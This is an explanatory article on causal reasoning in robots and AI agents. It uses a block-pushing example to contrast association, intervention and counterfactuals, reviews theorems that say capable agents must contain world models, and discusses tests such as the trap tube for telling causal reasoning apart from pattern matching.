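# Causal reasoning in artificial agents for physical tasks: what it requires and how it is tested

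## What is causal reasoning about a physical task?

Causal reasoning about a physical task is the ability to work out what an action would change in the world and to use the answer to choose what to do. People rely on it when they move a glass before wiping a table, or test a ladder before climbing it. Research on causal reasoning in artificial agents draws on robotics, machine learning and causal inference, the study of when data can support a claim about cause and effect. Engineers care about it because a machine can predict well from the patterns in its training data and still be wrong about what will happen when it acts, or when somebody changes the conditions.

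A robot that pushes wooden blocks across a table is an agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions from its observations and goal. The robot may also have a world model, which predicts the next state of the table from the current state and an action, but a policy can work without one by mapping camera images directly to arm movements. The robot will eventually encounter a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, such as a new set of blocks or a rougher table.

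Some of the blocks are heavy and some are light, but they look the same apart from their paint. Weight is therefore a hidden property, because it affects the outcome of a push but isn't visible in any image.

### Seeing red and painting red

Half of the blocks are heavy. The factory painted 90% of the heavy blocks and 10% of the light ones red, and the rest blue. A gentle push moves a light block with probability 0.9 and a heavy one with probability 0.2. The paint does not affect how a block slides.

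The camera picks out a red block. Will it move? Nobody has changed anything, so this is a question of association, of what one observation tells you about another. Nine red blocks in ten are heavy, which gives

P(moves | red) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

For a blue block the same sum gives 0.83. Now somebody takes a block at random and paints it red. That is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside, and the notation for it is do(colour = red), or do(red) for short. Paint does not make a block heavier, so the chance that this one is heavy is still one half:

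P(moves | do(red)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

The colour and the push are the same in both cases, and the chance of success has doubled.

Getting from 0.27 to 0.55 takes a causal model, a model of which variables affect which, and how, that predicts the results of interventions. One standard kind is the causal Bayesian network. It consists of a graph, whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop, and a set of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes, or parents. Those probabilities describe the variable's mechanism, the rule by which its direct causes fix its value or its chances. For the blocks, one arrow runs from weight to colour (the factory's habit) and one from weight to motion (physics). With every push gentle, the chance of any combination is a product:

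P(weight, colour, motion) = P(weight) × P(colour | weight) × P(motion | weight)

Every Bayesian network factors in this way, causal or not. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, count a network as causal if the result of any intervention follows from the truncated factorisation formula:

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over the variables that the intervention does not set

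Here v is a full set of values that agrees with x (any other set has probability zero), and paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. The formula omits the mechanism of each variable set by the intervention and keeps all the others. Painting a block removes P(colour | weight), because the factory no longer determines the block's colour, whereas merely seeing a red block removes nothing. After painting, P(weight) × P(motion | weight) remains, and summing over the two weights gives 0.55. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with the same structure. A potassium deficiency makes a woman more likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she has eaten a banana, but 0.26 if an intervention makes her eat one.

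Observations alone do not identify the right network. Suppose the robot's log records colour and motion but not weight. In a rival model, red paint is tacky and grips the table, so an arrow runs from colour to motion, with probabilities 0.27 and 0.83. This model reproduces every frequency in the log, but it predicts that a block freshly painted red will move with probability 0.27, which is wrong by a factor of two. More footage of factory-painted blocks will never distinguish the two models, but painting a few dozen blocks and testing whether they move would.

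In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactual. He holds that information from one level cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls these levels seeing, doing and imagining. It places ordinary supervised learning at seeing, and bandit problems, in which a program learns by trying options, at doing. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) notes that learned world models can support planning, but that even good predictions do not necessarily make them causally valid.

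Passive data could still give the right answer, 0.55, if the log included weight and weight were the only thing that affected both colour and motion. We would average P(moves | red, weight) over the weights of all blocks, without using the brush. This method is called backdoor adjustment. The assumption that nothing else affects both colour and motion has to come from knowledge of the factory. Pearl works through a three-variable example in which the assumptions have no testable implications, so the data can neither support nor refute them.

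In the same example, a causal model is useful even if the robot never paints a block. Suppose the robot always chooses blue blocks, which works 83% of the time. Colour is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts success in the training data without causing it. If the factory starts painting blocks at random, the success rate falls to 55%, the same as choosing without looking. A rougher table instead changes P(motion | weight) and leaves colour as informative about weight as before. The robot's designers can use the causal model to identify which factor to replace after each shift and which to keep. Richens and Everitt treat shifts like these as interventions, though they note that some changes, such as biased selection of cases, can't be treated this way. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that copes with enough shifts must have learned a causal model.

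### Would a harder push have moved it?

The robot gently pushes a red block, and the block stays where it is. It is now almost certainly heavy:

P(heavy | red, did not move) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.72 / 0.73 ≈ 0.986

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as whether a harder push would have moved the object. It is easy to confuse with a question about an intervention, such as whether a harder push will move the object now, which the robot can answer by pushing.

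The standard procedure for computing a counterfactual has a step that computing the effect of an intervention does not. As *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains, what actually happened carries information about the background state of the system, so the procedure first uses it to update the probabilities of the background factors, then changes the action, then works out the new result. This requires a structural causal model rather than just a causal Bayesian network. A structural causal model has an equation for each variable and an explicit term for everything left out. For the blocks, the equation is motion = f(weight, force, U), where U covers factors such as grit under the block, the exact point of contact and jitter in the motor.

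Suppose experiments have shown that a hard push moves every light block and 60% of heavy ones. The robot then knows exactly what each push does to each kind of block, but it still cannot answer the question without an assumption about U.

| What the imagined hard push shares with the gentle one | Chance that a stuck heavy block would have moved | Answer for this block |
|---|---|---|
| No chance factors: U falls afresh | 0.60 | 0.61 |
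| The same U, and more force never hurts | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| The same U, but a hard push fails on every heavy block that a gentle one would move | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If a hard push moves every block that a gentle push would move, heavy blocks divide into 20% that either push would move, 40% that only a hard push would move and 40% that neither would move. The gentle push failed, which rules out the first group, so half of the remaining blocks would have moved under a hard push. The last row is physically odd but possible, since a hard push might tip a block that a gentle one slides. No experiment on single pushes could distinguish between the rows.

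"More force never hurts" is a monotonicity assumption. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) describes such assumptions as plausible but untestable. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) explains that nobody can observe the noise under two different interventions at once, so a claim about how the two relate is unfalsifiable in principle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cancer rates with and without asbestos exposure only narrow the probability that one exposed patient would otherwise have stayed healthy to between 0.45 and 1.

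This problem can be smaller in physical tasks, because much of what looks like chance is the effect of something nobody recorded. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) reanalysed runs of 2,000 robot pushes on each of four surfaces. Every push was identical relative to the block, yet the blocks' paths scattered and even split into clusters. When they plotted the results against the block's starting orientation on the table, most of the scatter disappeared and the relation looked nearly deterministic, because friction differed with direction. Some noise remained, and they attributed the noise on two of the plastics to wear. The starting orientation would have been the same under a harder push, so a robot that records it can treat that part of U as data instead of making assumptions about it.

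The robot needs only the answer about interventions to choose its next push. Counterfactuals are useful afterwards, for explaining a single failure. *Towards a Causal Probabilistic Framework for Prediction, Action-Selection & Explanations* (Cannizzaro, Routley and Kunze, 2023) proposes using them this way for a robot that stacks blocks. After a tower falls, the robot would search the starting state, the sensor noise, the motor noise and the chosen action for the factor most likely to have been both necessary and sufficient for the fall.

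### What a physical task demands

Pushing blocks involves one action and one hidden property, but ordinary chores involve more. An agent can reason correctly about most of a chore and still fail at it. One example is a one-armed robot that has to put a carton of milk in the fridge.

| Demand | How the chore fails on this point alone |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects of actions | The plan has no step for opening the door, and the carton hits it. |
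| Contact and support | The robot lets go with most of the carton beyond the edge of the shelf. |
| Hidden properties | The grip suits an empty carton, and this one is full and slips out. |
| Order and timing | The plan has every step, but the robot picks up the milk first and has no free hand for the door. |
| Revision after failure | The carton is too tall for the shelf, and the robot keeps trying the same shelf. |

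An agent can fail a task by leaving out a step or by doing the steps in the wrong order, and these are different mistakes. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), which generates household tasks to provoke failures, classifies adding toppings before the base plate is down as an error of sequence, and trying to cook without having fetched the ingredients as an unmet prerequisite. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) found that the proprietary models of the time, which have long since had successors, handled the order of subgoals well, but missing steps were their most common execution error on BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household activities. Even OpenAI's o1-preview, which missed the fewest steps, left out a needed one in 25.0% of cases.

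More recent figures come from *RoboAgent* (2026), a system that plans household tasks by chaining basic skills. Ignoring preconditions, such as by trying to put something into a closed cabinet, accounted for 3% of its failures on one benchmark and 17% on another, ALFWorld. These are shares of failures, not attempts, so they can't be compared with the 25%. Misrecognised objects accounted for about 43% of the ALFWorld failures, which shows that an agent can fail a physical task for reasons unrelated to cause and effect. Results also depend on what the simulator checks. VirtualHome, another household simulator, does not check whether the agent is holding a cleaning tool before it washes something, so a plan that omits picking up a sponge still passes.

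Knowing what an action requires includes knowing which details don't affect it. For example, Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) write in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* that a good world model should predict that a cup will break if the plan omits opening the drawer, and that the cup's colour should not affect this prediction.

Contact and support have been studied more closely in block stacking, where small errors of position decide whether a tower stands. Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework*, put a physics simulator inside a causal model. For each candidate position on top of the tower, the system simulates the placement many times with random errors in sensing and movement to estimate the probability that the tower stands given do(place the block here).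 It then aims for the middle of the safe region. In simulation, it correctly judged the stability of 88.6% of 1,000 three-block towers and completed 94.2% of stacking tasks. The model takes mass as an input and represents uncertainty only in position and placement, so the result covers support but not hidden properties, which an agent would usually have to discover by acting, for instance with a trial lift.

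To revise its actions after a failure, an agent has to find out what went wrong. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, trained a causal Bayesian network on simulated attempts at stacking cubes and at dropping spheres into a container. After a failure, their method searches outwards from the failed state for the closest state that the network predicts will succeed, and reports the difference, for example that the upper cube was too high and too far to the right. On real robots, the predictions were correct 70% of the time for cubes and 72% for spheres. A follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), describes a network learned from 40,000 simulated stacking actions and used to correct a bad position before the robot lets go. Cannizzaro, Routley and Kunze object that contrastive explanations like these can differ from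 true counterfactuals when the outcome depends heavily on chance. The objection is fair and is another case of the problem of U, because the network has probabilities for cubes in general but no term for the chance factors in a particular drop.

### Three uses of the word "causal"

Many robotics papers have "causal" in the title, but they use the word in different senses. Some mean causal inference, with graphs and interventions as above. *CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to world action models, which are robot models trained to predict future video and the robot's actions together. Such a model can score a candidate movement by the future it predicts, but part of that future would have happened without the movement. For example, if the robot would have stayed near an object without acting, a movement that takes it slightly away can still score well. In the paper's graph,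 the current observation affects both the robot's choice of movement and how the scene develops on its own, which opens a backdoor path between movement and score. Setting the action with do(action) cuts that path. In practice, the system predicts one future with the movement and one without, then subtracts the second score from the first.

All candidates from the same observation share the same "without" future, so subtracting it cannot change their ranking. The subtraction sets the score for doing nothing to zero, which shows whether any candidate beats doing nothing. Both futures come from a learned video predictor, and drawing the graph does not make its predictions correct.

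Elsewhere, "causal" has its everyday sense of cause and effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* that video world models, which generate their predictions as video, can imagine the near future "by understanding the causality between actions and visual dynamics". This may be true, but it needs testing, and accepting it doesn't require assuming a causal graph.

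The same paper also uses "causal" in the term "causal attention", which restricts a network to using only earlier inputs. In attention, a network scores how much each input should count for each other one. A causal mask adds minus infinity to the score of every forbidden pair, which makes the weight of later inputs exactly zero. "Earlier" need not refer to time. A footnote in *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) defines causality by the order in which the network processes information. A mask over long stretches of video also doesn't guarantee the right order within them. *Hy-Nomas* (2026), a video world model, used causal attention between segments, but actions within a segment could still happen in the wrong order until a finer mask made such errors much rarer.

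Some uses of "causal" fall between these. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model that learns by predicting objects whose recent history is hidden during training. The paper states that "causal" here refers to predictive links from past to future that stay stable under this hiding, and that it does not claim to have identified causes. The model's predictor does not use causal attention either.

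A causal mask does not ensure that a network can predict the effects of an intervention, as the painted blocks show. A network with a flawless causal mask, trained on videos of factory-painted blocks, processes the colour, the push and the outcome in the right order and learns that red blocks move 27% of the time. It will still predict 27% for a block that somebody picked at random and just painted red.

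## Must a capable agent have a causal model?

A causal model gives the right answer for a freshly painted block, but that doesn't show that every capable agent needs one. With enough training on enough tasks, an agent might learn to handle new conditions without one.

Richens and Everitt cite Judea Pearl for the claim that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for something close to the opposite in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). As Richens, Abel and colleagues recount in *General agents contain world models* (2025), Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without any explicit representation of the world. A robot built on his principles would push a block, look at the result, and push again, without predicting where the block will end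 up.

For decades the usual reply to Brooks was the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), often quoted as "any good controller of a system must have a model of that system". The actual theorem is much weaker. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which can be the same for every state. By that standard, a robot that pushes with the same force whatever it sees has a model of the table. Since 2024, several papers have tried to prove something closer to the quoted claim.

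### Betting on somebody else's push

Richens and Everitt model the agent's environment as a causal Bayesian network. They add a decision, which can depend on what the agent observes, and a utility, a known function that scores the result. The agent's regret, δ, is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

The agent has to cope with local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as painting every block red or repainting each block in the other colour. Painting only the heavy blocks red is not local, because the rule depends on weight. Local interventions make sense for every graph, unlike rules that depend on other variables. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which shift is in force but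 cannot retrain. Being told the shift makes the task easier, so any knowledge the agent needs here, it also needs when the shift is unannounced.

Suppose a watcher stands beside the block-pushing robot and bets before each gentle push on whether the block will move. The watcher scores 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. An outsider who can see only the bets wants to find out how often heavy blocks move.

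If every block is heavy, the right bet is "stays", because heavy blocks move with probability 0.2. If somebody drags every block along by hand, the right bet is "moves". In a mixture, the block is heavy and gets the usual push with probability q, and somebody drags it with probability 1 − q:

P(moves) = 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

This falls to one half at q = 0.625, and there the best bet switches. The outsider doesn't know the 0.2, but can raise q in small steps until the bet changes, then solve 1 − 0.625 × (1 − p) = 0.5 to get p = 0.2. Other interventions work the same way:

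| What somebody does to the blocks | Mixed with | Bet switches at q = | Recovered chance of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes them all heavy | Dragging them by hand | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| Makes them all light | Holding them still | 0.556 | 0.90 |
| Paints them all red | Holding them still | 0.909 | 0.55 |
| Paints them all blue | Holding them still | 0.909 | 0.55 |

Weight affects whether a block moves, but colour doesn't. If red paint gripped the table, as in the rival network that fits the robot's log equally well, the switches for red and blue paint would occur at 0.685 (mixed with dragging) and 0.602. A watcher that still bets well after a repainting has therefore learned something that the log of colours and motions does not contain. The outsider can also work out h, the fraction of blocks that are heavy. With the weights left alone, the chance of moving is 0.55, and 0.2h + 0.9(1 − h) =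 0.55 only if h is one half.

The general proof follows this pattern, starting from the variables that enter the utility and working back through their causes. It holds the other variables fixed to separate direct causes from remote ones. Theorem 1 states that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility, including variables that affect it only through what the agent sees. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of a payoff but never its average, so it doesn't affect which bet is best. The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best under all shifts.

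Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. If the watcher's regret is at most 0.05, it can bet wrongly whenever the chance of moving is within 0.025 of one half. Its switch for heavy blocks could then come anywhere from q = 0.594 to q = 0.656, and the outsider's estimate would lie between 0.16 and 0.24. In general, the error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and very weak causal links can be missing from the recovered graph. Theorem 3 shows the converse, that given the causal network, one can compute the best policy under any of these shifts, for any utility function over the same variables. Together, the theorems show that being able to cope with the shifts is equivalent, in terms of information, to having the causal network.

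To meet these conditions, an agent has to cope with every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it never observes. No real robot comes close to doing this. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer of these shifts to have learned part of the network, but they don't prove how large a part.

I think the most useful consequence of the result is that if the training data cannot determine the causal network, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with all the shifts. A larger neural network doesn't help. The guarantee requires more information, such as experimental results, assumptions about the mechanisms or, in some cases, unlabelled observations from the new conditions.

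### When the agent does the pushing itself

The watcher's bet has no effect on the block. The 2024 proof depends on this, because its Assumption 1 requires that the decision not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. Classification and prediction tasks satisfy this assumption, but most control problems, including the robot's pushing task, violate it because the agent earns its utility by changing the world. The published theorem therefore does not cover most physical tasks. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to them, since they thought the assumption mainly simplified the proofs.

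Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved an extension for decisions that affect the environment, such as those of an industrial robot that handles tools, moves around and transforms products. They also applied it to sequences of decisions under partial observation.

A short paper by the same two researchers, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), sets out an algorithm that again relies on switching points. In its worked example the action affects a variable X, which may in turn affect Y. With X set to 0, the best action switches at q = 5/7, which gives a probability of 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7 that Y is 0. With X set to 1 the probability is 0.1, so X does affect Y. (The paper prints the utility as "D AND Y", but its numbers fit an agent that is rewarded for matching Y.)

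This algorithm requires optimal policies, whereas the 2024 result allows some regret. It must also be given a list of the variables that the action directly changes, and it does not recover the mechanisms of those variables. For a robot pushing a row of blocks, it could recover whether a sliding block knocks over the next one, but not how the push makes the first block slide, which is the mechanism the robot most needs to get right.

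### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues instead study an agent that acts on its environment from the start. They keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite set of states and at least two actions, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the state exactly, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

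A goal is a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually, and goals can combine in sequence or with "or". In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of success on every goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent must succeed at least 20% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent reaches 40% of the time.

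Their main theorem is that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from either-or queries. Suppose a push moves a block half the time. The agent must make the push 25 times, putting the block back after each try, and can aim for either at most k successes or more than k. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. When k is small, "more than k" is the better choice. As k rises, an optimal agent switches to "at most k" at the median number of successes, which here is 12 or 13, so the estimate is 12/25 = 0.48 or 13/25 = 0.52. The estimate uses only the agent's first action in each query, so the pushes don't need to be observed.

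Each try counts as two sub-goals and the opening commitment as one, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. With P = 0.5 the bound is

- δ = 0: √(0.5 / 50) = 0.10
- δ = 0.5: √(0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.14

The true error is smaller in this case. The exact binomial probabilities imply that an agent with δ = 0.5 has to switch somewhere between k = 11 and k = 14, so the estimate is within 0.06 of the truth.

The theorem also gives a rate for small δ and large n, δ/√n + 1/n. For an optimal agent this rate shrinks as 1/n, while the bound shrinks only as 1/√n, so the bound is correct but loose for good agents. The appendix derives the bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and spread of the number of successes, and the bound holds for every δ below 1. It derives the rate by approximating the binomial distribution with a normal one, which works only when δ is small and there are many tries.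 An optimal agent switches exactly at the median, which is never more than one success away from the mean, so over 25 tries its error is at most 1/25 = 0.04.

Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals, since for any δ below 1 the error bound goes to zero as n grows. At a given depth, though, the bound can be too loose to be useful for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is about 0.02 even for an optimal agent, which is twice the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions with a model that leaves out the one push in a hundred that tips over a glass, which is a serious gap for a household robot.

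Agents that look only one step ahead do not need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be met immediately after the first action, even an optimal policy implies no bound on any transition probability. To choose between a gentle push and a hard one, such an agent only has to know which is more likely to work. It would act the same way whether the chances were 0.2 and 0.6 or 0.8 and 0.9.

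They also tested the recovery procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But every agent learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent that has one, using its choices alone. It is not evidence about agents trained without a model, which are the subject of the dispute.

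### Which causal relations the probabilities leave open

A table of transition probabilities contains less information than a causal model of the environment. Suppose that when a robot presses a button, nine times out of ten a conveyor belt starts and a lamp comes on within the same time step, and otherwise neither happens. The belt's circuit might power the lamp, or a light sensor might start the belt when the lamp comes on. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, and so is the best way to start the belt. But if somebody unscrews the bulb, the button will still start the belt in the first case and not in the second.

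Richens and colleagues make the same point more generally, using two state variables, and conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In the 2024 theorem, the agent needs the full network because it is tested on changes like the missing bulb, which the 2025 theorem does not include.

The table does contain the effects of the agent's own actions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, so that P(next state | state, action) equals P(next state | state, do(action)), the recovered probabilities can be used to answer questions at the second of Pearl's three levels. In general, they are not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as the one about the stuck block, even when the agent is optimal and the recovery is exact. The exception is an environment without chance,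 where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Agents that cannot see everything

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which rules out hidden properties such as weight. It also assumes a deterministic policy and a limit on the failure rate for every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) loosens all three assumptions. It extends the theorem to policies that choose partly at random and to one version of partial observation, and finds that less general agents also carry enough information to reconstruct the environment. The original queries relied on the agent's ability to tell which of two events is more likely, not on moving cleverly through the world.

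Nayebi replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret over a set of bets. Suppose a bet has one option that wins with probability 0.75 and another that wins with probability 0.25, and the agent picks the worse one a fraction w of the time. It then wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, which is 0.5w less than the best possible 0.75. Dividing that loss by 0.75 gives a normalised regret of two thirds of w. If the agent's regret on bets like this averages at most 0.05, it picks the worse option at most 7.5% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore choose mostly correctly when the odds are clearly uneven. It can still choose wrongly often when the odds are close to even, because those mistakes add very little regret.

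Nayebi calls results of this kind selection theorems, because they show what internal structure good performance requires. The one about memory is the most relevant to physical tasks. Suppose a robot lifts a block to feel its weight, then puts it down among others that look the same. The camera image is now the same whether the block is heavy or light, but a gentle push will move it with probability 0.2 if it is heavy and 0.9 if it is light. A robot that doesn't remember the lift has to bet the same way in both cases on whether the block will move. If half the blocks are heavy, its best option is to bet "moves" every time, which gives no regret on light blocks and a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 on heavy ones. Its average regret is therefore at least 0.375. Any robot that does better must retain some information from the lift in its memory.

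The trace only has to distinguish pasts that call for different bets, so it need not represent weight. A tester also can't tell from simple bets how strongly the agent expects an event. Nayebi gives an example of two partly observed environments in which the best bet is the same on every test even though the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the tester has to offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and then vary those odds. With ten lotteries per event and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15.

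All of these conclusions depend on what the bets are about. If a block's weight never affects the outcome of a bet, the agent can ignore weight without doing any worse.

### What is left of Brooks's view

These theorems show that an outsider can calculate a model from an agent's choices, but not that the agent stores the model in any recognisable form or uses it to decide. For the push that works half the time, an outsider could recover the probability from a list of the agent's opening moves for each value of k, even though the figure 0.5 appears nowhere in the list. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but leave open whether the agent plans with it, which can only be found out by testing the trained network itself.

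They still conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a main reason for avoiding explicit models. I accept only part of that. The theorem shows that agents that can handle deep goals cannot avoid learning how the environment behaves, so avoiding that learning is not a reason to leave out a model. But Brooks was objecting to explicit representations. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) points out that his argument leaves room for implicit models. The theorem gives no reason to think that a separate prediction module would be easier to train or work better than a policy with the same information spread through its weights.

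The form of the queries also matters, because the agent must commit itself with its first action, before it has seen any of the 25 pushes, and cannot revise its choice later. A robot of the kind Brooks had in mind does well when it can look again and correct itself, which the queries don't allow. Many physical tasks leave plenty of room for correction, as when a robot wiping a table goes back over a spot it missed. Others, such as pouring or cutting, are closer to the theorem's setting, because the first mistake may be final.

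How much a robot has to know also depends on how much we ask of it. Harwood and colleagues calculated the information in a policy that is optimal for a single reward. They considered a fully observed environment with n states and m actions, and assumed that all possible transition probabilities were equally likely at the start. There are mⁿ ways to assign one action to each state. Swapping the labels of the actions turns any of these policies into any other, so each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is exactly n log₂ m bits of information. The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, and for the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

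For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the same environment takes 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 separate probabilities, so the optimal policy for one task contains only a small part of it. Writing the policy out as a list of actions also takes about 46 bits, and the theorem shows that, under these assumptions, every bit of the list is information about the environment. The assumption of complete ignorance is unrealistic for physical tasks, where objects fall and slide in regular ways and a designer knows a good deal in advance.

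*Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that people, too, often learn and use incomplete, approximate causal models, and that a causal model is useful to an agent only as far as it leads to useful actions. This view fits the theorems better than Pearl's position or Brooks's. A robot that does one job in a fixed setting may need only a few facts about cause and effect, and it need not represent them explicitly. An agent needs more causal knowledge as its goals get longer and more varied, but it needs a full causal network only if it must cope with interventions on everything that affects its success.

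## How can causal reasoning be told apart from pattern matching?

Suppose a robot moves the right block by pushing it in 99 out of 100 trials. It may use a causal model to work out what each push would do. Or it may search ten million recorded pushes and repeat the successful one from the scene most like the current one. Both methods produce the same behavior on familiar blocks. A higher score wouldn't show which method the robot uses, because adding more recordings also raises the score.

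The recovery theorems can't distinguish causal reasoning from pattern matching in practice, because nobody can test a real robot on every shift or goal they require. But a robot that relies on stored cases won't have one for every scene. If scenes differ in ten features with ten possible values each, there are ten billion possible scenes, and ten million recordings cover at most one in a thousand. A tester can look among the missing scenes for ones where a robot that copies stored cases would act differently from one that reasons causally.

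### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Example with the blocks | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired interventions | Run one scene twice, changing only the paint or only the weight | Which variables affect the agent's output, and in which direction | Other variables and values; a store that covers both scenes also passes |
| Transfer | Use a new pairing of block and surface, or a block heavier than any in training | How far success extends beyond the training cases | Why an agent fails, since poor vision or clumsy movement has the same effect |
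| Control tasks | Paint the blocks so that colour no longer goes with weight | That the agent does not depend on one particular shortcut | Shortcuts that the tester did not think of |
| Internals | Find a signal in the network that follows weight, then alter it | Whether the network represents weight and whether its output depends on it | How the agent behaves in conditions nobody has tried |

A paired-intervention test needs one change that affects the outcome and one that doesn't. Repainting a block should not change the prediction, while swapping a light block for a heavy one should lower the predicted chance that the block moves from 0.9 to 0.2. Both changes are needed because a robot that gives the same answer for every block passes the repainting check, and a robot that changes its answer after any intervention may pass the weight check. The robot also has to lift each block before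 answering, or it could not know about the swap. What-If World, a benchmark for video world models, uses comparisons of this kind.

Holding everything else fixed is harder when the agent takes instructions in words. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of an apple that falls in a generated video. The model may have inferred the fall from the apple's lack of support, or it may have followed a prompt that mentioned falling. To help separate these explanations, a tester could use two prompts that differ only in whether the apple rests on a table, neither of which mentions falling.

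A transfer test can present a new combination of familiar things, a value outside the familiar range, or a whole new setting with the same causal structure. According to *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), people can carry a causal structure over to a new setting after very little exposure, while classical reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, fail badly. CausalWorld, a simulated environment in which a robot moves blocks, lets researchers test transfer by varying properties such as mass and size.

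Researchers who look inside a network usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a variable such as an object's weight from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found a readable signal of physical plausibility inside video diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, even though their videos can break the same physical laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that if a probe can recover several different descriptions of the world from a network, probing can't show which of them the network relies on. Researchers can test this by changing the network's internal activity directly, setting the signal for weight to "heavy" and checking whether the predicted motion changes.

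### The trap tube

Animals can't explain their choices, so psychologists who study them have long relied on control tasks. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* calls the trap tube the most widely used test of whether animals understand cause and effect when they use tools. The trap tube is a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in the floor. The animal uses a stick to push or pull the food out of one end. If the food reaches the hole, it drops into a trap and the animal can't get it.

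In the original version of the trap-tube task, designed for capuchin monkeys, the trap is in the middle of the tube and the food is to one side of it. An animal can succeed every time by putting the stick into the end farther from the food. This rule depends only on distance, so an animal can succeed with it without knowing what the trap does.

*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes how researchers altered the tube to expose such rules. They moved the trap to one side and put the food in the middle, equally far from both ends. The distance rule then favors neither end, but an animal can still succeed by always pushing the food away from the trap. Chimpanzees tended to do that, and kept doing so when the researchers turned the trap upside down so that it could no longer catch anything.

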